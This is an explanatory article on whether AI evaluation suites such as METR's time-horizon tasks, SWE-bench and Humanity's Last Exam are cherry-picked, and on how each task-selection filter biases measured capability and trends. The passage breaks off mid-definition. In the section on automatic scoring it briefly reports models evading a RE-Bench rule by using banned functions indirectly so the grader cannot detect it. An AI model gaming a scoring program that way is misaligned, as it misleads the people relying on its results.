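# Do AI benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to automate? How to test an evaluation suite for cherry-picking

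## What does it mean to say that an AI benchmark is cherry-picked?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called a task suite, on which researchers score AI models to compare them with each other and with earlier models. Some suites consist of exam questions, others of jobs that would take a programmer an afternoon. People mainly use the score as evidence of how well a model would do at something else, such as paid software work or AI research, so the choice of tasks affects how good that evidence is.

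Much of the argument about cherry-picking concerns a single benchmark. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, gives AI models a suite of tasks, mostly in software, and times people it hires to do the same tasks. It then works out each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's first chart of these horizons, from March 2025, showed the best models' horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019, according to its announcement of a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). The chart spread widely, and two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that it helped to stir up advocacy for a slowdown of AI development.

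The complaint against METR's benchmark is that METR picks the tasks that are easiest to automate and tests almost only newly released proprietary models. On the forum Hacker News, a commenter, ben_w, gave the common reply that the hardest tasks were beyond the models of the day when METR announced the benchmark, and that models still manage them only erratically. The chart also includes models going back to 2019. The tasks don't sound easy, either. In one, the model has to write a Python library for an authorisation standard, and in another it has to fix gradient and memory bugs in a machine-learning library until all the tests pass.

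The reply is right on the facts about the models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which gives the current estimates, covers models from 2019 on. Its update log includes several open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download), such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. These facts don't establish whether METR has tested the right models to support a claim about a trend.

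The reply only partly settles the question about the tasks. It shows that METR did not fill the suite with things that machines could already do. But a suite can be hard at launch and still be unrepresentative. Repairing a program until its tests pass and agreeing with three colleagues on what the program should do might each take a person two hours. Perhaps no model of early 2025 could do either, but models might manage one within a year and the other only after ten. A suite made only of the first kind would have been hard at launch but unrepresentative. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the time-horizon paper, writes in a note on its limitations for METR (2026) that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in one to two years. The difficulty at launch was therefore part of the design, and we can learn little from it about how the tasks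 compare with other work.

The reply is also out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as close to saturation, meaning that the best models mostly solve the hardest tasks and the suite no longer separates them. Since May 2026, METR has marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Its next large evaluation came out in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). It adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

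### What a time horizon is

Nguyen and Fithian give the exact definition. Suppose that tasks come from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and that each task has a human time $T$, the time a skilled person needs for it. For a given model, let $p(t)$ be its average chance of success on tasks from $\mathcal{D}$ with $T = t$. This is the model's success curve, and the definition assumes that it falls steadily as $t$ grows. The model's q-time horizon is then the human time at which the curve has fallen to $q$:

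$$\mathrm{th}_q = p^{-1}(q)$$

The horizon at $q = 0.5$ is the number on METR's best-known chart. Nguyen and Fithian give the example of GPT-4, whose horizon is about 4 minutes. The horizon does not measure how long a model can run unattended, and models that solve a task usually solve it much faster than a person would.

METR estimates the curve by fitting a logistic function, an S-shaped curve, to a model's successes and failures against the logarithm of human time. In the notation of METR (2026), a research note on modelling assumptions, the horizon at any success rate $p$ is

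$$h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ measures how steeply success drops with length. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of half an hour.

Nguyen and Fithian analyse public data from the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. The data cover 26 models' attempts at 228 tasks, grouped into 79 families of similar tasks whose results tend to be correlated. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the times from successful human attempts, and there were typically about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

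A model's 50% success rate on tasks of a given length mostly reflects a mixture of tasks it can do and tasks it cannot, rather than an even chance on each task. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon it puts at around 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeds every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern across the whole table. If repeated runs were independent, with success probabilities that depended only on a task's length, about 60% of the sets of runs by one model on one task should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Changing the mixture of tasks therefore changes the horizon, even if the model and the human times stay the same.

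### Representative of what?

In the definition, $\mathcal{D}$ combines two things that survey researchers would separate. The target population is all the tasks that a score is meant to generalize to, such as all paid software work. The sampling frame is a list from which tasks can be drawn, such as an occupational database or a set of job postings. For a pollster, the target population is the voters and the sampling frame is the electoral register. When the pollster draws names from the register at random, every voter on it has a known chance of being sampled, so the pollster can say how far off the result is likely to be.

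METR has no such register. Kwa concedes that the distribution behind the suite is "not super well-defined", and METR says it learned the importance of defining a distribution clearly when it enlarged the suite without rigid selection criteria. There are therefore several candidates for the population. METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer with little knowledge of the project could finish in two hours. Most users of the chart seem to have something wider in mind, such as all software engineering, all the work needed for AI research, or everything that people do at a computer.

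The choice of population matters a great deal. Kwa reports that when METR applied its method to other fields, it found fairly similar time horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight. The same suite can therefore represent one population of tasks well and another very badly, so a critic who calls it biased ought to say which population they mean. Nguyen and Fithian have a checklist for whether time horizons measure what we want them to measure, and its first question is whether the tasks are representative of real ones. They assume for their own purposes that the answer is yes. It is reasonable to leave that question to others, but it means that their improved curves cannot settle the dispute about selection, and neither can METR's.

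### Three different charges

People who say that the benchmark is cherry-picked may be accusing METR, or METR's readers, of quite different things.

The most serious charge is cherry-picking in the strict sense, which means choosing tasks, models or dates because of the result they give. A critic who makes this charge needs evidence about conduct, for example that METR dropped a batch of tasks after seeing the scores. METR's best-known critics do not offer any. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attacks METR's chart but calls the people there honest and competent. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, is much harsher, but he credits METR with having been upfront about how unrealistic its tasks are. He finds it less candid about the small and unrepresentative group of people who supplied the human times, which is a flaw in the measurement rather than in the choice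 of tasks. METR has also published results that make the models look less capable, including that they do worse on messier tasks (tasks with more of the features of ordinary work that tests usually lack, such as unclear goals, other people or serious consequences for mistakes). An organisation determined to show a steep curve could have withheld that finding, so its publication is some evidence against the charge, though not proof.

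A suite can favour machines without anyone intending it to. Naam argues that benchmark builders need tasks a program can grade, which draws them towards clearly defined tasks and away from the messier ones people face at work. METR admits in its original paper, in a passage Witkin quotes, that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended. This alone doesn't imply higher scores, since clearly defined tasks could be just as hard for a model. Kwa gives a reason to expect them to be easier in a note for METR. AI companies train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Any task a program can grade can be used for this training, so models will tend to be better at the tasks that are convenient for test builders. Kwa accepts that selection bias is possible here, although METR tries to design tasks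 that are equally fair to people and machines.

*Interpreting the METR time horizons post*, an essay on the original study, objects that the study left out the problem domains with which current language models struggle. This is broadly true of the suite, but it doesn't tell us why METR left them out. Without knowing the reason, it is easy to confuse a choice made for convenience with one made in bad faith.

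Another problem is over-reading, in which people draw conclusions that an honest but narrow test doesn't support. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who took METR's time-horizon chart as a sign that artificial general intelligence is near, worriers who saw evidence of an approaching apocalypse, and chief executives who changed strategy because AI might replace whole departments. The chart covers programming and AI research, and by itself supports none of these conclusions. The journalist Derek Thompson repeats a complaint by Sydney Von Arx, of METR's technical staff, that people read too much into it. METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs: the human times are those of people new to the project, the tasks come from a few fields, and most jobs involve other people and standards of success that no algorithm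 can score.

METR's tasks don't involve colleagues, which could reflect cherry-picking, convenience or over-reading. If METR had tried tasks with colleagues and dropped them because models failed, that would be cherry-picking. If such tasks were just too expensive to run and score, leaving them out would be convenience. METR says plainly that its tasks are self-contained, so a reader who predicts the end of office work from them is over-reading. New tasks would help with convenience but do little about over-reading, which calls for a narrower claim.

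### How selection moves a score

Selection bias is the gap between suite and population results that arises because a task's inclusion is related to how well models do on it. A short formula gives its size. For each task in the target population, let $s$ be its chance of inclusion in the suite and $p$ the model's chance of success on it. A task counts towards the suite's average in proportion to $s$, so the suite's mean score, apart from the luck of the draw, is $E[sp]/E[s]$, where $E$ stands for the average over the population. The population's mean score is $E[p]$. Subtracting one from the other gives

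$$\text{suite mean} - \text{population mean} = \frac{E[sp] - E[s]\,E[p]}{E[s]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,p)}{E[s]}$$

The covariance in the numerator is positive when the model does better on the tasks that are more likely to be included. It is negative when builders favour tasks the model fails, which makes the model look worse than it is. If inclusion is unrelated to success, the gap is zero, even if the suite looks odd.

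The formula does not include motive, so a dishonest researcher and an overworked one with a limited budget produce the same bias if they produce the same $s$.

Adding tasks by the same procedure makes a score more precise but does not change the bias. METR's error bars do not capture this bias, because METR computes them by randomly resampling task families, tasks and attempts from the suite itself and measuring how much the horizon varies. For Claude Opus 4.5, Kwa gives a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval is already very wide, and it covers only the random variation from sampling METR's own tasks, not any difference between those tasks and work outside the suite.

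The formula needs one adjustment for time horizons. The success curve compares tasks that take humans the same amount of time, so the relevant covariance is the one among tasks of equal length. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, another essay on the suite, counts 82 of the 228 tasks at under four minutes. That many short tasks would badly inflate a plain average score, but they need not inflate a time horizon, as long as the fitted curve has the right shape. An excess of machine-friendly tasks among the two-hour ones would inflate the horizon.

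Now for some invented numbers. Suppose that checkable tasks, those whose success a program can judge, make up 20% of the work in some population and 80% of the suite. (Each checkable task then has sixteen times the chance of inclusion that any other task has.) At first the model succeeds on 40% of the checkable tasks and 10% of the rest. The suite shows 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%. The true figure for the population is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%. Some time later a new model succeeds on 80% of the checkable tasks. What happens to the population depends on whether the rest has improved as well:

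| Success on the other tasks | Suite, before | Suite, after | Population, before | Population, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles, from 10% to 20% | 34% | 68% | 16% | 32% |
| Stays at 10% | 34% | 66% | 16% | 24% |

In the upper row, the suite's scores are about twice as high as they should be, but its proportional growth is right because both the suite's score and the population's double. In the lower row, the growth is also wrong, because the suite's score nearly doubles while the population's rises by half.

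The two cases are hard to tell apart from the overall score, which is 68% in one and 66% in the other, a difference that would be lost in the noise of any real benchmark. Reporting the two kinds of task separately would help only somewhat. In a suite of 228 tasks, about 46 would be of the less checkable kind, and telling the cases apart would depend on whether the new model solved about nine of those or about five. If the suite had contained no such tasks, no reanalysis of its scores could have distinguished the two cases.

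### Level and trend

The two rows of the table correspond to two claims that people make with METR's chart. An error in level is a mistake about how capable models are now, and an error in trend is a mistake about how fast they are improving.

METR expresses the trend as a doubling time, which is how long the best models' horizon takes to double. With $\beta = 1$ again, suppose that at every task length the odds of success on real work are a quarter of the odds on the suite. A model with a two-hour horizon on the suite then has a half-hour horizon on real work. As long as the factor stays at four, both horizons double at the same pace and form parallel lines on METR's logarithmic scale, so the suite gives the right doubling time even though it overstates the horizon on real work. But suppose the factor grows from four to sixteen while the suite horizon climbs from 2 hours to 32. The horizon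 on real work then goes from half an hour to 2 hours. It doubles twice while the suite horizon doubles four times, so the true doubling time is twice as long as the measured one.

Kwa's defence of METR relies on this distinction. He says he does not know whether Claude Opus 4.5's true time horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. He also says the most important numbers in the original paper were the slope of the long-run trend and the date when that trend would reach month-long tasks.

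Errors in the human times can behave this way. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in those times. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check whether METR's stronger engineers tended to get the harder tasks. If they did, the error would grow with task length, and the doubling time could change as well.

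Selection bias could likewise be steady or growing. Kwa's point about reinforcement learning gives some reason to expect it to grow, at least while AI companies put more effort into training on gradable tasks than on anything else and the gains do not carry over to other tasks. Naam thinks the bias is growing. He uses records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart overstates both the level and the rate of progress on real work.

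Even when the trend is right, a wrong level shifts every forecast date. Naam points out that a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. METR estimates that the doubling time for models since 2023 is 131 days, and at that pace AI performance on real work would trail its performance on the suite by about two and a half years. If the gap is widening, the delay will grow too.

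## How are benchmark tasks chosen, and which way does each filter push the score?

Before a task counts towards a benchmark score, somebody has to invent or find it, package it so that a model can attempt it, and decide to keep it. Each step filters out some tasks. A filter raises the score if models would do worse on the tasks it removes than on those it keeps, and lowers the score if they would do better. Test builders apply several filters, some of which raise the score while others lower it, so a critic can't establish the overall bias from one filter alone.

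### How METR built its suite

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced METR's time horizons, used 170 tasks from three sources. Ninety-seven come from HCAST, a collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems with a working time of eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66, called software atomic actions (SWAA), for the study. These take people from 1 to 30 seconds. In one of them, the model has to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password.

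METR already had a preliminary trend when it wrote the SWAA tasks. In exploratory work on nine models from 2023 and 2024, using only HCAST and RE-Bench, it had found that the horizon doubled about every six months. But the error bars were very wide, and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about three months. The team wanted to extend the trend back to 2019, but HCAST's shortest tasks, at about a minute, were too long for that because GPT-3 failed every one.

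Someone who writes new tasks after seeing a trend can easily cherry-pick, even by accident. METR guarded against this by writing all 71 draft tasks before running any model on them, and by developing the prompt on a separate set. It then dropped five tasks that more than one human tester had failed, so the models' results didn't affect which tasks were dropped. The task writers presumably had a rough idea of what GPT-2 could do, so the blinding wasn't perfect, but it is a better safeguard than many benchmarks have.

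Kwa and colleagues say much less about how METR chose the HCAST tasks. They used only a subset of the collection, and they refer readers to HCAST's own paper without explaining how they picked the subset or how many candidate tasks METR turned down. METR also keeps most of the tasks private so that nobody trains a model on them, by accident or on purpose. That is a good reason, but it prevents most outsiders from checking whether someone picked easy ones. According to Kwa's January 2026 note for METR, METR planned to include most of HCAST in the enlarged suite, so the choice of subset should matter less there.

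METR also checked that every task was possible by having a person complete it at least once from the instructions provided. It then timed professionals with about five years' experience on average, who earned bonuses for finishing and for being faster than other testers. The timing took more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. For 21 tasks, METR used a researcher's estimate instead. According to Kwa's note, building and timing tasks were so expensive that the team did the least work that would give a sufficiently robust result.

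### How the tasks differ from ordinary work

In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues list five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones:

- A program decides the final score. This restricts the form a solution can take and reduces the need for sensible value judgements.
- The model never has to coordinate or compete with other agents.
- Few HCAST tasks, and no SWAA tasks, depend much on making good use of a limited resource.
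- Very few tasks punish a single mistake, whereas one blunder can ruin a game of chess.
- The environment mostly stays as it is unless the model changes it.

METR also notes in the paper that no task requires a mouse, that too few tasks demand very high reliability, and that the suite leans heavily towards software engineering and machine-learning research. METR expected most of these differences to make the tasks easier for models, and models did worse on the messier tasks within the suite. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* fairly points out that METR discussed these gaps in the paper and that later discussion often overlooked them.

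Cost explains part of the list. Kwa and colleagues say they kept to tasks where one mistake wouldn't ruin an attempt, partly to make human timings cheaper. If one mistake can ruin an eight-hour attempt, METR may pay for eight hours of an engineer's time and get no usable measurement.

HCAST also favours text-based tasks because current models handle text better than images. Most of its tasks need no vision, and a model can solve all of them by editing text through a command line. This is the closest the paper comes to choosing tasks for the result they give, though METR states it openly. The choice doesn't mislead readers who take the suite as a measure of text-based work. Readers who apply the score to all computer work would greatly overestimate the models, since METR found much shorter horizons for operating a computer by sight.

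### Collecting tasks from existing work

A test builder can also collect work that people have already done, which ought to keep the builder's preferences out of the test. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) does this with GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. Users of a software project report bugs and request features there in posts called issues. A programmer who wants to change the code submits a pull request, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. Each task gives the model an issue and the code as it was before the merged change, and the model has to write the change itself. A program then runs the project's tests on the result.

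Jimenez and colleagues started with 93,139 pull requests and ended with 2,294 tasks, or about one in forty:

| Stage | What a pull request needed to pass | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | It came from one of 12 popular projects in the Python language | 93,139 |
| Selection by attributes | The maintainers had merged it, it resolved an issue, and it changed the project's test files | 11,407 |
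| Trial run | The code installed and ran, and at least one test failed before the change and passed after it | 2,294 |

The tasks are far from a random sample of pull requests, even though nobody looked at a model's answers at any stage or picked tasks by taste. Django, a framework for building websites, supplied 18% of the pull requests and 37% of the tasks, while Matplotlib, which draws charts, supplied the same share of pull requests but only 8% of the tasks. One possible reason is that the look of a chart is harder to test than the output of a web server. The rules also removed every change that lacked a written issue or a new test, and every proposal that the maintainers rejected. The median task has a description of 140 words and a solution of about 15 changed lines in a single function.

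Later projects have relaxed some of these rules. SWE-bench used only heavily downloaded packages, while *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) requires more than 1,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. That left 8,577 Python projects, and further requirements on activity and licensing reduced them to 2,609. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a collection for less common programming languages, requires only ten stars. It still accepts only merged pull requests linked to exactly one issue, which excludes changes that addressed several reported problems at once. These requirements are harder to drop than popularity because the issue provides the task's instructions and the merge is evidence that a solution exists.

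Most of these rules probably make the tasks easier for a model than the average pull request. The best model at launch, Claude 2, still solved only 1.96% of them, even though no rule excluded tasks that models could already solve.

### Self-contained, clearly specified and cheap

Benchmark tasks usually have to be self-contained, meaning they come with everything needed to do them. Kwa and colleagues say their tasks need much less context than the average task in the middle of a larger project. They use "context" to mean what an experienced employee knows that isn't in the task description, such as how similar bugs arose in the past or whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

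METR tried leaving this filter out on a very small scale, with five issues from one of its own code repositories. Its staff had needed these issues fixed anyway, nobody screened them for automatic scoring, and the repository's maintainers graded the solutions by hand. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix them. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' success rates were roughly what one would expect from the contractors' times, and worse than one would expect from the maintainers'. The easiest issue for the maintainers, adding simple comments to ten files, took them less than five minutes, but the models failed it in all of their roughly 30 runs.

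The size of this bias depends on whom the reader compares the model with. A self-contained task takes a newcomer and someone who knows the project similar amounts of time, because it requires little background knowledge. On work that depends heavily on context, a model's time horizon may be about right when measured in contractors' hours but several times shorter when measured in maintainers' hours. Five issues from one repository are too few to estimate how many times shorter.

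SWE-bench gives some evidence about the same filter, with more tasks but older models. Jimenez and colleagues varied how much code Claude 2 had to sort through. It solved 1.96% of the tasks when a simple search tool picked the files, 4.8% when they gave it exactly the files that the real solution had changed, and 5.9%, three times the first score, when they also cut those files down to the relevant lines and their surroundings. They also made SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version with 300 tasks that are more self-contained and mostly concern bugs. All six models they report did better on it than on the full suite. Claude 2 went from 1.97% to 3.00%, but 3% of 300 is nine tasks, so chance could explain much of any one model's gain.

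Choosing self-contained tasks raises the score, but it may also make improvement look slower than it is. If newer models are getting better at finding their way around a large project, the gap between their scores on self-contained tasks and on other tasks is shrinking, so a suite of only self-contained tasks misses some of the improvement.

Clear specification is a related requirement. SWE-bench Verified is OpenAI's version of SWE-bench, checked by human engineers. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) reports that they removed unclear issues and tasks whose tests were too strict. Both removals raise scores. A test that rejects correct solutions is a measurement error, so removing it makes the score more accurate. Vague requests, however, are an ordinary part of a programmer's job, and programmers handle them by asking for clarification. Removing these requests makes the score a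 fairer measure of coding skill but less representative of the job.

Tasks also have to be cheap enough to build and run. Kwa's note for METR describes a trade-off between realism, diversity, the one-off cost of building a task and the cost of each run. Researchers run many models on every task, several times each (about eight times in METR's original study), so the cost of each run adds up. This filter could push scores either way, because an expensive task isn't necessarily hard for a model. In practice it probably raises them, because a live customer, a changing environment or a colleague who answers questions makes a task expensive to run, and METR lists those features as missing.

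### Tasks that a program can score

Automatic scoring has an effect even if nobody trains on the tasks. A program checks what its author thought of checking, and a solution can pass while being useless to the person who needs it. METR reports that AI agents' performance drops substantially when it judges their work as a whole and not just by an algorithm. One of the RE-Bench tasks shows a cruder form of the problem. It asks for a language model built without certain standard functions, and models sometimes use those functions indirectly, in a way that the scoring program can't detect. (Kwa and colleagues say that this didn't meaningfully affect their results.)

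A scoring program can also be too harsh. Jimenez and colleagues removed tasks whose tests called functions the original programmer had newly created, because nobody could guess the functions' names from the issue. Keeping such tasks would make models look worse than they are. On balance, though, METR's comparison suggests that automatic scoring overstates their ability.

Training adds to the bias. Reinforcement learning takes far more attempts than people could mark, so developers need tasks with clear instructions, an environment to work in and a scoring program. Benchmark tasks that pass the usual filters have all three. Training on thousands of similar tasks, rather than on the benchmark itself, is enough to inflate the score if the skills carry over more readily to the benchmark than to ordinary work.

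In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that making gradable tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance at all would essentially require METR to build more realistic training environments than the AI companies do, "which is hard". He doesn't say how large the overestimate is. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises the same problem in its caveats about METR's results, noting that all the tasks were automatically scorable and that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks.

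SWE-bench shows how easily one procedure can produce both test and training material. Jimenez and colleagues released the benchmark with 19,000 training examples, collected from 37 other Python projects by almost the same method. They did not require these examples to include tests, because they only meant to train models to imitate existing solutions. Reinforcement learning does need tests, and newer collections supply them in bulk. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) keeps only pull requests that add or change tests, so that a program can verify the solutions. After this step, it has about 580,000 candidate tasks from some 21,000 repositories, roughly fifty times the 11,407 that SWE-bench had at the comparable stage. *daVinci-Env* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that turns filtered pull requests into working environments, which removes much of the manual labour.

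If this training increases the bias, progress could appear to accelerate. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the apparently faster growth in horizons since 2024 might come from training models to carry out long sequences of actions, with rewards for good outcomes. They think such training is more likely than not to speed up the trend, but say it could instead have given a one-off boost from easy gains. To the extent that the gains don't carry over to other work, the acceleration is limited to gradable tasks.

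For forecasts, an error of this kind is more serious than a constant one. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which o1 has a horizon of 39 minutes and the horizon doubles every 218 days. AI would then reach month-long tasks about 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that would add 0.6 years. If the true doubling time were twice as long, it would add another 4.8 years.

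### Questions kept because models failed them

Other filters make models look worse. Jimenez and colleagues write that a good benchmark needs tasks that stump existing models but have solutions that are easy to verify, so the same builders have reasons to push scores both down and up. Some builders ensure difficulty by running models on each candidate task and keeping only the ones the models fail.

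*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 public questions in over a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, competing for $500,000 in prizes. Before submitting a question, they had to try it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if it contained no image. All the models had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 produced questions that passed this check. Human reviewers then reduced these to the 2,500 public questions and a private set.

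In the first results, GPT-4o answered 2.7% of questions correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are partly by design, and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. The four models scored above zero mainly because models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so some that had failed a question during the filtering got it right later.

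#### Unfairness to the models in the filter

Filtering out the tasks that a model can solve lowers that model's score more than its rivals' scores, because the tasks that only its rivals can solve remain. Figures from SWE-bench, which did not use such a filter, show how large the effect could be. Given the right files, Claude 2 solved 110 tasks and SWE-Llama 13b, a smaller model that the SWE-bench team had trained, solved 91. Claude 2 solved only 42% of the tasks that SWE-Llama solved, or about 38. Suppose the team had used Claude 2 as a filter and deleted the 110 tasks it solved. On the remaining 2,184 tasks, the same answers would have given Claude 2 a score of zero and put the weaker model, SWE-Llama, ahead with about 53 solved, or 2.4%.

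On Humanity's Last Exam, the models outside the filter scored higher on average than those in it, but we can't tell from this how unfair the filter was. DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5% and o3-mini 13.4%, both on text-only questions. They are reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, and would probably have beaten most of the filter models anyway. Grok 2, also outside the filter, scored only 3.0%. Using filter models from three companies should have spread the disadvantage but didn't remove it.

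#### Why later progress looks steep

Let $f$ be the share of the original questions that at least one filter model could answer, and let $P$ be the share that a later model can answer. Suppose that the later model can answer everything that the filter models could. Its score on the questions that survived the filter is then

$$\frac{P - f}{1 - f}$$

If the filter models could answer a share $f$ of the original questions, each extra point a later model scores on those questions becomes $1/(1-f)$ points on the filtered test. When $f$ is half, a later model that answers 60% of the original questions scores 20% on the filtered test, and one that answers 75% scores 50%. Each extra point becomes two, and it would become ten if $f$ were 90%. On Humanity's Last Exam, about four in five attempts failed to get past the models, which would give a factor of about five. This is only a rough guide, because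 contributors could revise a question and try it again.

The steep rise reflects real improvement on the surviving questions, but it misleads people who take it as the rate at which models are improving at academic questions in general. Phan and colleagues seem to have expected such a rise, since they thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, less than a year after the test came out.

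This kind of filter also raises the share of questions with wrong official answers. Imagine 1,000 submitted questions, of which 50 have a wrong official answer, and suppose that the models can answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter leaves 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, since a model that gives the true answer to a faulty question is marked wrong. The faulty share rises from 5% to about 21%. Phan and colleagues didn't expect their reviewers to check a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. After two rounds of audits and corrections, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. Some of that reflects honest disagreement at the edge of a field, but whatever part is error lowers the highest score a perfect model could reach.

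### METR's one-to-two-year window

METR doesn't filter its tasks this way. Kwa and colleagues criticise the practice for biasing comparisons with people, and give Humanity's Last Exam as an example. They also say that METR didn't design the HCAST tasks to be as hard as possible, and that someone with a few years' experience in the field should be able to do most of them. But METR still aims mostly for tasks one to two years ahead of current models, according to Kwa's note. That tends to exclude tasks METR expects current models to be able to do, much as the exam excluded questions that models got right when tested.

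If METR selects tasks beyond the ability of current models, the effect on the time horizon depends on how it makes those tasks hard. Making them longer doesn't bias the horizon, because the success curve compares tasks that take people the same time. But if METR looks for two-hour tasks that are harder for models than most two-hour tasks, the horizon will be too low.

The upper edge has the opposite effect, and critics have paid it less attention. Suppose there are 100 kinds of two-hour task that no model can do today. Models will master 40 of them within two years and the other 60 much later. A builder who can tell which are which, and who only wants tasks that models may manage soon, will fill the suite from the 40. Two years later, models score 100% on the suite but 40% across all 100 kinds. Both scores were 0% at launch, so checking them then could not have revealed the problem.

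Real builders can't forecast that well, and METR may judge what models will soon be able to do mostly by task length. Builders also have a sound reason for the window, since a task that no model solves for ten years can't be used to measure progress in the meantime. Still, the better METR's forecasts are, the more its suite will consist of tasks on which progress is fast. Checking whether this has happened would require METR's list of the tasks it considered too far off.

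### Counting only the successful people

Another filter applies to the human attempts used to time tasks. In METR's data, 286 of the 558 timed attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded, and METR calculates the length of an HCAST task from its successful attempts alone. People who would have needed much longer often gave up, which the pay scheme encouraged, so the recorded times are skewed towards faster people. If a task would take a typical professional six hours but the people who completed it took four, a model that solves it gets credit for a four-hour task.

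Kwa and colleagues conclude that leaving out failed human attempts makes models look less capable than they are. METR left them out because many people seemed to fail for lack of the right expertise or because they lost interest, so their failures were weak evidence of how long the task was. The bias should be worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded. Since only recent models can do those tasks, METR may also be underestimating the pace of improvement.

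The table shows which way each filter probably pushes the results of METR's and similar tests when readers treat them as a measure of ordinary work. Most of the entries on level are supported by some evidence, but most of those on trend are based on reasoning alone.

| Filter | Measured level | Measured trend |
|---|---|---|
| A program must be able to score the task | Too high | Too fast, if gains from training on such tasks only partly carry over to other work |
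| The task must be self-contained | Too high, compared with people who know the project | Too slow, if models are getting better at handling context |
| The instructions must be clear | Too high | Unknown |
| The task must be cheap to build and run | Probably too high | Unknown |
| The task must be doable as text | Much too high for work that needs vision | Depends on whether visual skills improve faster or slower than others |
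| Current models must fail the task | Too low at first, above all for models used as the filter | Too fast afterwards |
| Models must seem likely to manage the task soon | Little effect at launch, too high later | Too fast |
| Only successful human attempts count towards the task's length | Too low | Too slow, if the effect grows with task length |

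## How much of real work do existing benchmarks cover?

If benchmark builders prefer tasks that are self-contained, cheap and easy to score, some kinds of work should be missing from their benchmarks. We can look for the gaps by comparing benchmarks with O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks occupations down into tasks and activities. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) used O\*NET to sort the tasks of 43 benchmarks.

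### Sorting benchmark tasks by occupation and activity

The 43 benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks. Every benchmark tests agents, which are AI systems that act step by step in an environment such as a web browser. At least some tasks in each benchmark correspond to real work. The 43 include SWE-bench but not METR's suite.

Wang and colleagues built two taxonomies from O\*NET. The domain taxonomy divides work into 23 job families (such as business and financial operations), then into occupations (such as accountant), and then into tasks (such as preparing journal entries). The skill taxonomy divides work by what people do, whatever their job. It starts from four broad categories (taking in information, mental processes, interacting with others, and work output) and ends in 41 activities, such as "getting information". One benchmark task can belong in several places in both taxonomies.

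GPT-5, a language model, received each task's instructions together with the whole taxonomy and listed every branch that applied. To save money, the researchers sampled the larger benchmarks in small batches until new batches added hardly any new categories, which left 10,288 tasks. GPT-5 found a valid place for 91.2% of these in the domain taxonomy and for 95.5% in the skill taxonomy.

Human annotators checked a sample of 90 tasks and agreed with GPT-5 on 90.9% of the domain assignments and 89.3% of the skill assignments. (An appendix gives 92% and 93%.) But they graded GPT-5's answers rather than sorting the tasks from scratch, so they may have accepted plausible answers too readily. Most of the disagreements were about vague tasks, such as "build a music recommendation system", which could belong to media or to computing.

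Coverage is the share of categories that a set of tasks touches at least once. For a set of tasks $\mathcal{E}$ and a taxonomy $T$, it is

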